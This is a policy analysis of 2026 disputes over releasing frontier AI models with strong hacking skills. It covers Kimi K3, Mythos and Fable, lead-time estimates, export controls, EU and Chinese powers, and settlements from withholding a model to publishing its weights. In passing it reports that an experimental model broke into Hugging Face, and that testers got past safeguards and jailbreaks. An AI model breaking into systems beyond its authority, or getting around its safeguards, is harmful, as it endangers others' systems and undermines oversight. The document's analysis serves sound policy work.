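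A model's success on a test can also overstate what it could do in practice. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers put there on purpose. AISI has since built networks with stronger security, but these also lack human defenders, and the institute warns that completing them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network. A government worried about pathogens would learn almost nothing from these hacking tests and needs different testers.

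A short test can usually establish a minimum for how dangerous a model is under favourable conditions, but it cannot establish that the model is safe to publish. No tester could prove that within two weeks, even if a government demanded it.

### Is the danger new?

Parties who accept the same result may still draw opposite conclusions from it. Moonshot could have pointed out that four publicly available closed models had already completed "The Last Ones", two of them succeeding in six or seven out of ten attempts. An American official could have answered that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot easily do. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, had reached only step 11 on average.

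The official has the stronger argument, because Moonshot was about to publish the weights. An open-weight release should be compared with what attackers can already download, or can extract from hosted models despite safeguards and monitoring. Moonshot's comparison would be more persuasive if it had proposed to keep Kimi K3 hosted behind safeguards of similar quality. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop the testers from using it to develop attacks.

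The June dispute over Fable 5 also depended on what each side compared. Anthropic was comparing one finding and the officials were comparing whole models, so more testing of the same kind would not have brought them closer to agreement.

Comparisons can also go out of date within weeks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its unusual hacking skill, but AISI soon found similar skill in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. The danger remained, but Anthropic could no longer contain it by restricting its own model.

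Developers' own scores seldom establish what a model can do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. These results are consistent with the government test, since a model can be close to the frontier in general and well behind it at hacking. But a company that has just told customers that its model rivals the best in the world will find it hard to tell a government that the model adds nothing new.

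The parties would benefit from agreeing on how to compare the model with its rivals before anyone sees a score. They can name the rival models, decide whether to test them with safeguards on or off, and fix the number of attempts. This takes an afternoon, but agreeing is much harder once each side knows which choice favours it.

### How much time there is

The parties can use a model's head start only until the first of three events: the developer releases the model, someone else makes an equivalent available, or the model leaks. They also use up part of that time deciding what to do. The usable time $U$ is therefore

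$$U = \min(R, E, K) - D$$

where $R$ is the time until the announced release, $E$ is the lead, $K$ is the time until a leak and $D$ is the time the parties need to decide. If $U$ is zero or negative, the event happens before they have agreed on anything.

For Kimi K3, $R$ was eleven days. Testing took seven, which left four for governments to read the results, agree on a request and put it to Moonshot. Fable 5 was already on sale when the White House intervened, so $R$ was zero, and officials resorted to a 90-minute deadline for withdrawing the model.

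$R$ is the easiest of these periods to change, because the developer chooses the release date and can postpone it by agreeing to a standstill. But a standstill achieves very little after a rival has released an equivalent model or somebody has stolen the weights. If the developer's lead over its rivals is four months, the last two months of a six-month delay are of little use to the government.

$K$ is mostly guesswork, because too few thefts of weights are publicly known to calculate a rate. If the parties assume a 5% chance of theft each month, the chance within six months is about 26%, which is too high to ignore but depends entirely on the assumed 5%.

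$D$ includes testing, approval by each agency and the talks themselves, and it tends to be longer than planned. If officials use the full 30 days of early access before they begin to discuss terms, a quarter of a four-month lead will be gone by the first meeting.

### Estimates of the lead

Most estimates of $E$ are based on past releases. AISI gave open and closed models the same tasks, matched each open model to an earlier closed model with a similar score, and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it tested the models on few networks but many short tasks.

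Epoch AI similarly combines many benchmarks into indexes. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. In a newer comparison from December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

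| Source | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Mythos 5, hacking | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4–14 |
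| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, various skills | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| Anthropic | Other developers and Mythos-level capability | 6–12 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate compares countries and goes back to 2023, so it includes a period when the gap reached 14 months. Its four-month estimate compares open with closed models and covers only early 2026. Open models also look about four months closer on public benchmarks than on private ones, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they have seen. The private tests and the hacking tests are better guides for a negotiation about misuse.

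Anthropic's figure is a forecast about one level of capability. It was much too long for closed competitors, since GPT-5.5 arrived the same month as Mythos Preview, but its low end looks about right for open weights. In August, GLM-5.3 was still at the level closed models had reached at the start of the year, before the large jumps of April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Mythos Preview.

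In the December result, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easier of two versions of a small company network in three attempts out of ten, and Mythos 5 did so in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On the harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. That is too few attempts to rank the two models, but enough to show that people can now download a model in the same class. AISI itself says the gap has "broadly held". The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027, which is between one and thirteen months from December.

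These lags are measured from one release date to another, which can mislead negotiators. A developer may finish a model weeks before announcing it, while its rivals keep working. If it holds the model back for two more months, the rivals will be two months closer to matching it when it comes out. Negotiators should therefore count a six-month lead from when the model was ready for release, and delaying the release does not extend that lead.

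Some planners estimate how fast a rival could catch up if it tried, rather than relying on past averages. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an American lead of seven months over China but bases a four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. This approach suits a rival short of computing power but would allow too much time for one that already has the chips.

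### An illustrative example: repairs before an equivalent appears

Suppose a withheld model has found flaws in 100,000 systems, and nobody can start repairs until the parties agree on who may use the model. Defenders then repair a quarter of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, so after $t$ months of work they have repaired a share of $1 - 0.75^t$. The number of systems and the repair rate are invented. The example also ignores leaks and assumes that the developer waits, so the lead is the only limit on the time available.

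| Lead | Length of talks | Time for repairs | Repaired | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 weeks | 5.5 months | 79,400 | 20,600 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 57,800 | 42,200 |
| 4 months | 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 63,500 | 36,500 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 25,000 | 75,000 |

With either lead, the longer talks roughly double the number of systems still vulnerable when the equivalent appears. The delay adds about 38,500 vulnerable systems with the shorter lead, compared with 21,600 with the longer one. If defenders also needed a month to write the fixes, three months of talks with a four-month lead would leave no time for repairs.

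Each month the parties spend talking uses up a month of the lead. If they spend two months establishing whether the lead is four months or six, they will have at most four months left. They would usually do better to plan for four months and start immediately.

They can also avoid much of the loss by letting some defenders begin while the talks continue. Suppose organisations responsible for half of the systems get hosted access on the first day, and the talks still take three months. The number repaired then rises from 57,800 to about 70,000 with a six-month lead, and from 25,000 to about 46,700 with a four-month lead. Hosted access can be withdrawn, so neither side gives up much by agreeing to it early.

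The repair rate matters at least as much as the lead. If repairs proceed at 5% a month instead of 25%, about 75,000 systems remain vulnerable even with two-week talks and a six-month lead. Faster talks would then hardly help, and the parties should focus on getting repairs installed.

Repairs also carry a risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 built attacks from published fixes that worked on six releases of Firefox and cost roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can do this with a model they can already download, even though it is weaker than the withheld one. For those flaws, the time available is the gap between publishing a fix and installing it, which may be days.

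## What each government can compel a developer to do

If talks with a developer fail, a government can do only what it has the power to order, so a developer will weigh any request against that power. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. No law required this, but Anthropic had lost two models to an export order earlier that month.

An order is useful in release negotiations only if officials can issue it before the release date and it applies to the developer or a company the developer depends on.

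### Export controls in the United States

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models with an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein explains.

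The letter's legal basis is weak for a hosted model. Traditional export controls assume that an item moves from one country to another, but the weights of American frontier models typically stay on computers in the United States, as Tech Policy Press points out. The department can also treat the release of a technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the controls. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights or code.

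The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on foreign nationals expressly excludes finished programs. It is hard to see why distillation should make the rule treat a hosted model differently.

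Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a particular kind of answer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use.

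Weights fit export law much better, since they are the technology itself. A letter sent to an American developer before it published a model's weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received. It could still fail, because the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put closed models' weights on the control list. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer might argue that publishing its model removes it from the controls.

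None of this helped Anthropic in June, because courts work more slowly than the Commerce Department. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic could have tested the order by defying it only if it kept Fable 5 online under threat of criminal penalties. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that a challenge would succeed, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

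Legal doubt matters more in a long dispute, because an official can use a contested power to gain a few weeks, but it is a poor basis for keeping a model off the market for a year. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what legal authority, tests and criteria his department had relied on, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

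### Voluntary testing and the pressure behind it

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gives the government no power to stop a release, and developers may decline to offer early access to the models it covers. Forecast International thought the government had "almost certainly" not finished setting the thresholds for covered models when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ten days after the order.

Under the arrangement, OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 and its launch plans, and they asked it to begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes this as formalising government approval for the release of frontier models.

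That describes the outcome fairly, but "formalising" goes too far, because OpenAI could in principle have launched anyway. The Commerce Department would then have had to send another letter on the same contested legal basis. Neither side seems to have wanted to test this. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which senators sent to the administration in August, notes that many questions about implementing the order remain and calls for a statute so that companies and their customers know the rules.

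The government's testing body, CAISI, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were told in the autumn to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This reporting arrangement may speed up decisions, but it also makes it harder for a developer to trust that a bad test result is purely technical.

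A separate accord from September covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The six companies have since promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may eventually give officials better evidence, but they cannot delay a launch.

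### The free-speech objection

A law that required a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. They are numbers that nobody reads, and people download them mainly to run a program. But researchers also share their work by publishing weights, and a licence would make them ask the government's permission first. American courts are deeply suspicious of such prior restraints, although in 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

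Vagle advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. These could follow the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Censors could hold up a film only briefly. They then had to go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court had to rule promptly.

Similar rules would suit a negotiation over a model quite well. The government would get a short delay, and the developer would know when it ended. Officials would also have to show a judge their evidence, which they failed to show Anthropic in June. However, tests of a model's hacking skill may be classified and may take longer than a court would allow.

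The objection may also apply to hosted models. Legion Legaltech argues that Fable 5's answers are "informational materials", a category Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three proposals to replace this improvised system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

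| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over a release | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Advanced models would need approval before release | Introduced |
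| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised, no Republican formally on the new version |

The MONITOR Act would change a negotiation most, because a model would stay off the market if the government did not respond. Under the other two, officials would have to act to stop a release. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways, since its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve.

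None of the three is law, and none is likely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats will have the majority in the next one, but the president can veto what they pass.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, those measures would not have started until June 2028. If a dispute arises in the next few months, the administration's fallback remains another export letter.

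The proposals would do less about foreign models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" who trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That wording includes a large Chinese developer selling to Americans. In practice, an American regulator could bar such a company from the US market but could not make it keep its weights private.

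### What Beijing can order

China's government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), but whether it wants to is uncertain.

In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Limits on publication would probably hurt Z.ai more than ByteDance, which already kept its main models closed, or Alibaba, which had held back one of its strongest. One of Z.ai's directors has said the company has to be open to enter the American market because people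 there do not accept its hosted service.

A more detailed plan came from a roundtable that the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court had convened in May. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** developers file with a regulator.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers undergo a security assessment and face export controls.
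- **Core technology bearing on national security:** in principle developers do not publish it, or they open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

The plan does not specify which tier a particular model belongs in. Kimi K3 would probably fall in the middle tier, where an official could still approve its release. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a rule that would leave less room for judgement by banning the publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer flaws would have blocked the release of both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

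By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the case for tiers to a general audience. But Cheung and Wang wrote in mid-August that the idea had not entered legislation, and Webster thought Beijing was still undecided. Chinese developers have kept publishing model weights since then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 later in August, and in November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. If Beijing now has a danger threshold for open weights, either K3.1 Pro falls below it or officials judged its release worth the risk.

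They have several reasons to accept some risk. Once a model's weights are published, Chinese ministries, banks and the military can run it offline, and no foreign company can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to it. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run such a model at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones.

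Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches its domestic internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. A foreign government that wants Beijing to hold back a model would therefore do better to present evidence of the danger to Chinese systems than of the danger to its own, especially if the two countries are rivals.

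### What the European Commission can order

The EU's powers apply to any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how EU lawmakers rushed to add generative models to the draft AI Act in 2023. The Act imposes special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Free and open-source models are exempt from some requirements unless they carry systemic risk.

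The Commission acts through its AI Office, usually in stages. The office can demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, through hosted access or by examining its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, this is a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for a company with an annual turnover below €500 million, and a well-funded start-up might decide to pay that rather than comply.

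The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue" before any such request. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding and close the matter. This is arguably better suited to a negotiated settlement than anything in American law. Anthropic's commitments to Washington in June were voluntary, and the only enforcement was the possibility of another letter.

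The European Commission's enforcement process under the EU AI Act is slow. The Commission does not approve models before release, and it has to hear the developer before fining it. A process with documents, tests and a dialogue is unlikely to produce an order within two weeks. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

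### Kimi K3: eleven days in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and was the largest open model in the world, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). The city was promoting the model two days after the launch, so local officials, at least, were not trying to hold it back.

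On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". He also called for security and control in the same speech, so Webster disagrees with observers who took the remark as Beijing's final position on open weights. Still, a developer ten days from publication could hardly have read the speech as an instruction to stop.

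Moonshot also had practical reasons to publish the weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once the weights were public, other companies could host the model on their own machines. American chip controls may therefore have made publication more attractive, since a company short of chips has more to gain from letting others run its model.

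On 22 July, about a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions or a place on the Entity List if theft was confirmed, according to Caixin Global (2026). American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to a firm on that list. Others in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries, or labels showing where a model came from.

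These threats gave Moonshot little reason to delay. Bessent had threatened punishment for the alleged theft, so the company could not escape it by keeping the weights private. If anything, a firm that expects to lose access to American suppliers has an incentive to publish before that happens. To stop the release, officials would have needed to threaten punishment for the release itself and promise none if Moonshot waited.

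It would also have had to be credible, and opposition from American industry was making that difficult. The open letter of 24 July in favour of open weights went from 25 signatory organisations to 132 within days, and a separate coalition of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed sanctions. The British and American test results published on 23 July did not help the case for urgency either, because they placed Kimi K3 well behind the frontier in hacking.

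A US "is informed" letter applies to companies under American jurisdiction, but Moonshot was publishing its own weights from China. The EU's enforcement powers would not begin until 2 August, six days after the release. Only the Chinese government could have stopped the release in time, and Webster infers that its officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. The download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Once the weights were public, even an order from the Chinese government could not have recovered the downloaded copies.

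### Controls that still work after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger of a model with public weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The weights file itself is a poor chokepoint because American export rules exempt published software, and Congress has barred the use of emergency sanctions powers against informational materials, a limit that a court might apply to weights.

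Controlling hardware is more promising. Just holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Running it for many users takes far more, and Webster estimates that the hardware for the most capable open models costs up to millions of dollars. Governments that control the supply of chips can therefore limit how many copies a hostile state or company runs at once, but they cannot stop a criminal from renting a few machines for an afternoon. People can also compress the model to fit on fewer chips.

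Chip controls also work slowly, and some chips get past them. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which suggests that the controls constrain Chinese developers. Kimi K3 still came out, and analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) saw it as evidence of the controls' limits. In early December members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects US policy to settle somewhere between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

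A government could probably act fastest by regulating hosting. Most users of a model this large rent access from a company that runs it rather than downloading it. A government can regulate hosts in its own territory, for example by requiring them to check their customers or filter dangerous requests. In the United States, a possible legal basis is Executive Order 13873, which concerns technology from foreign adversaries. The order targets imports, so it was a bad fit for Fable 5 but fits a Chinese model better. Hosts in other countries could still offer the model without filters.

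Restrictions on commercial use reduce the danger even less. A government can bar its agencies and contractors from using Kimi K3, and large companies would mostly obey a wider ban. Moonshot can also set conditions in its licence, as it did for the earlier model K2, when it required big commercial users to display the model's name. A criminal group would ignore these restrictions, and a ban that covered security firms would mostly hurt defenders.

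### The powers compared

The speeds below are estimates, except where a law or a past case fixes them. "Published weights" means copies that people have already downloaded.

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | Reaches a foreign developer? | Reaches published weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" export letter | US Commerce Department | Hours | Rarely; it binds companies under US jurisdiction | No |
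| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other US agencies, with the developer's consent | Up to 30 days before release | Only if it volunteers | No |
| Blocking powers in the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals | US Commerce Department, if Congress passes one | Not yet law; SAFE AI's emergency orders would start almost at once | In the US market | No |
| Entity List or sanctions | US Commerce Department or Treasury | Days or weeks | Yes, through its suppliers and customers | No |
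| Order not to publish | Chinese government | Probably hours or days | No, Chinese developers only | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall under the AI Act | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | Probably months | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | No, though it can limit further supply in the EU |
| Rules for companies that host models | Each government, in its own territory | Days for a voluntary removal, months for a new rule | Yes, through local hosts | Partly; it covers hosted copies |
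| Chip export controls | Mainly the United States | Months or years | Yes | Indirectly; they limit how many copies someone can run |

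## The terms on offer, from withholding a model to publishing it

A government that can delay a release still has to decide what terms to ask for. The developer could keep the model to itself, publish the weights, or accept something in between. Some of these options work well in sequence. For example, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first and published the weights last. The set-up times below are estimates based on the cases of 2026 and assume that the developer cooperates.

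| Settlement | Time to set up | Who bears the cost | How it tends to fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete withholding | Hours | The developer loses all sales; defenders lose the tool | A rival releases an equivalent, or someone steals the weights | Mythos 5, 12–26 June |
| Trusted-partner access | Days for a short list, weeks for a long one | The developer loses most customers; defenders off the list get nothing | Outsiders get in through a partner | Mythos Preview |
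| Staged release | Days | Later users wait; the developer cannot plan its sales | The next step keeps slipping | GPT-5.6 |
| General hosted access with safeguards | Weeks or months | Users get some harmless requests refused | Someone finds a jailbreak | Fable 5 since July |
| Publication after removing dangerous knowledge | Weeks or months of retraining | The developer pays for the training | The skill survives, or someone trains it back in | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
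| Publication if the model passes tests | Weeks | The developer waits; the public bears the risk of a wrong result | The tests miss something | DeepSeek's policy |
| Unconditional publication | Hours | Governments lose all later control over the model | Nobody can correct a mistake | Kimi K3 |

### Withholding the model completely

A developer can withhold an unreleased model by not launching it, and can take a hosted one offline within hours. While the model is unavailable, the developer earns nothing from it and defenders cannot use it.

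A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it internally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown software flaws before announcing the model. That work was useful, but a model that is not on sale can also do harm, as when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July. An agreement to withhold a model should therefore specify what the developer may do with it internally.

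Developers can also delay a model before they start training it. Anthropic postponed the first phase of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Until training starts, the new model has no weights to steal, but the delay gives defenders no head start because there is no model for them to use yet.

### Trusted-partner access: Mythos Preview

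Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to members of Project Glasswing. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic looked for partners whose software many people depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

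Published counts of these partners range from 12 to about 200. Anthropic named 12 organisations at the launch, including itself, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It had also given access to more than 40 others, and later referred to the whole group as "roughly 50 initial partners". It then proposed adding about 70 more, and the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, bringing the total to the figure in CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*.

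Herrera and Nolan reported that the government approved a list of 111 organisations before Anthropic added about 50 more, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If all of these organisations were new, the expansion totalled about 160, close to the 150 that Anthropic announced. If the 111 included the original partners, the final total would have been about 160 instead of 200. The first reading fits better, though it would mean that officials eventually approved a larger expansion than the one they had opposed. The total of 200 also overstates how many organisations were using the model in early June, because each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

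Officials gave the risk of misuse and limited computing capacity as their reasons for opposing the 70 additions. Unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview "through private channels" soon after its launch, Security Boulevard reports, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of another product in March. Officials also feared that more users would slow the model down for government agencies already using it.

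The first reason is a good argument for a short list. If each partner independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of partners whatever the true figure. Anthropic can cut off an intruder once it notices, so the damage depends mostly on how closely it watches the accounts.

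Anthropic could have addressed the worry about capacity, which is not really about safety, by reserving computing power for government users. That would have been a much smaller concession than leaving 70 organisations without the model.

By early June, after eight weeks, the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. Adding partners therefore helps most when they maintain the affected software and can fix it, so a government has reason to ask about a candidate's repair staff as well as its security.

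The main weakness of any such list is that it covers too few people and organisations. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the best tools. Two hundred partners are about one in a thousand of those, although many of them write software that the others use. In October the company replaced the single list with a verification programme. Security teams can apply for whichever of its three levels of access suits their work, and existing Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access.

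Mythos models are still not generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The price has fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. So trusted-partner access can last well beyond an emergency and earn the developer money.

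### One model in two versions

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos to the public under the name Fable, with more safeguards. These are the most open terms that still let the developer withdraw the model. On one test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to the safeguards. The loss is small for scientists, but security researchers would lose much more.

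Safeguards take time to build, and outsiders find it hard to judge when they are ready. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level capabilities generally. A week later it launched Fable 5. The launch was consistent with that statement because Fable 5 passes dangerous questions to a weaker model, so it was not supposed to offer the full hacking skill. But an official who had read the 2 June statement had some reason to be nervous about the launch.

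A government negotiating this kind of settlement should ask for the safeguards before launch. In June the US government and Anthropic tested and rebuilt the safeguards after customers had already lost access to the model.

### Staged release: GPT-5.6

OpenAI always planned to release GPT-5.6 to the general public, so its talks with the government were about who would get the model first. In late June 2026, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to start with a few approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and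 approved the model.

Altman told his staff that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The administration allowed it on roughly that schedule. OpenAI probably had an easier time than Anthropic because it had been working with officials on the release since before the June order and had no customers to disconnect.

The restriction divided people who had mostly supported the administration's AI policy. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic earlier in June, warned that the country was departing "at our peril" from a strategy of encouraging innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Aaron Levie, head of the cloud company Box, argued that progress had come from developers constantly overtaking one another. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the change "hugely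 bearish" for investors. The restriction might also slow American developers without slowing their Chinese rivals.

A two-week delay is a weak example of that danger, because it uses up about a tenth of a four-month lead and some customers already had the model. Axios also cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If they were right, any delay would have been pointless. But British and American government testers still found Kimi K3 well behind in July, so there was probably still a lead to protect.

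The complaints about procedure are more convincing. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build a business around "a moving target". Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, welcomed the government's involvement as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed out that if the rules were clear, developers could game whatever benchmarks they relied on. Officials can avoid much of the uncertainty and gaming by announcing what they will test and when they will decide, while keeping the test questions private.

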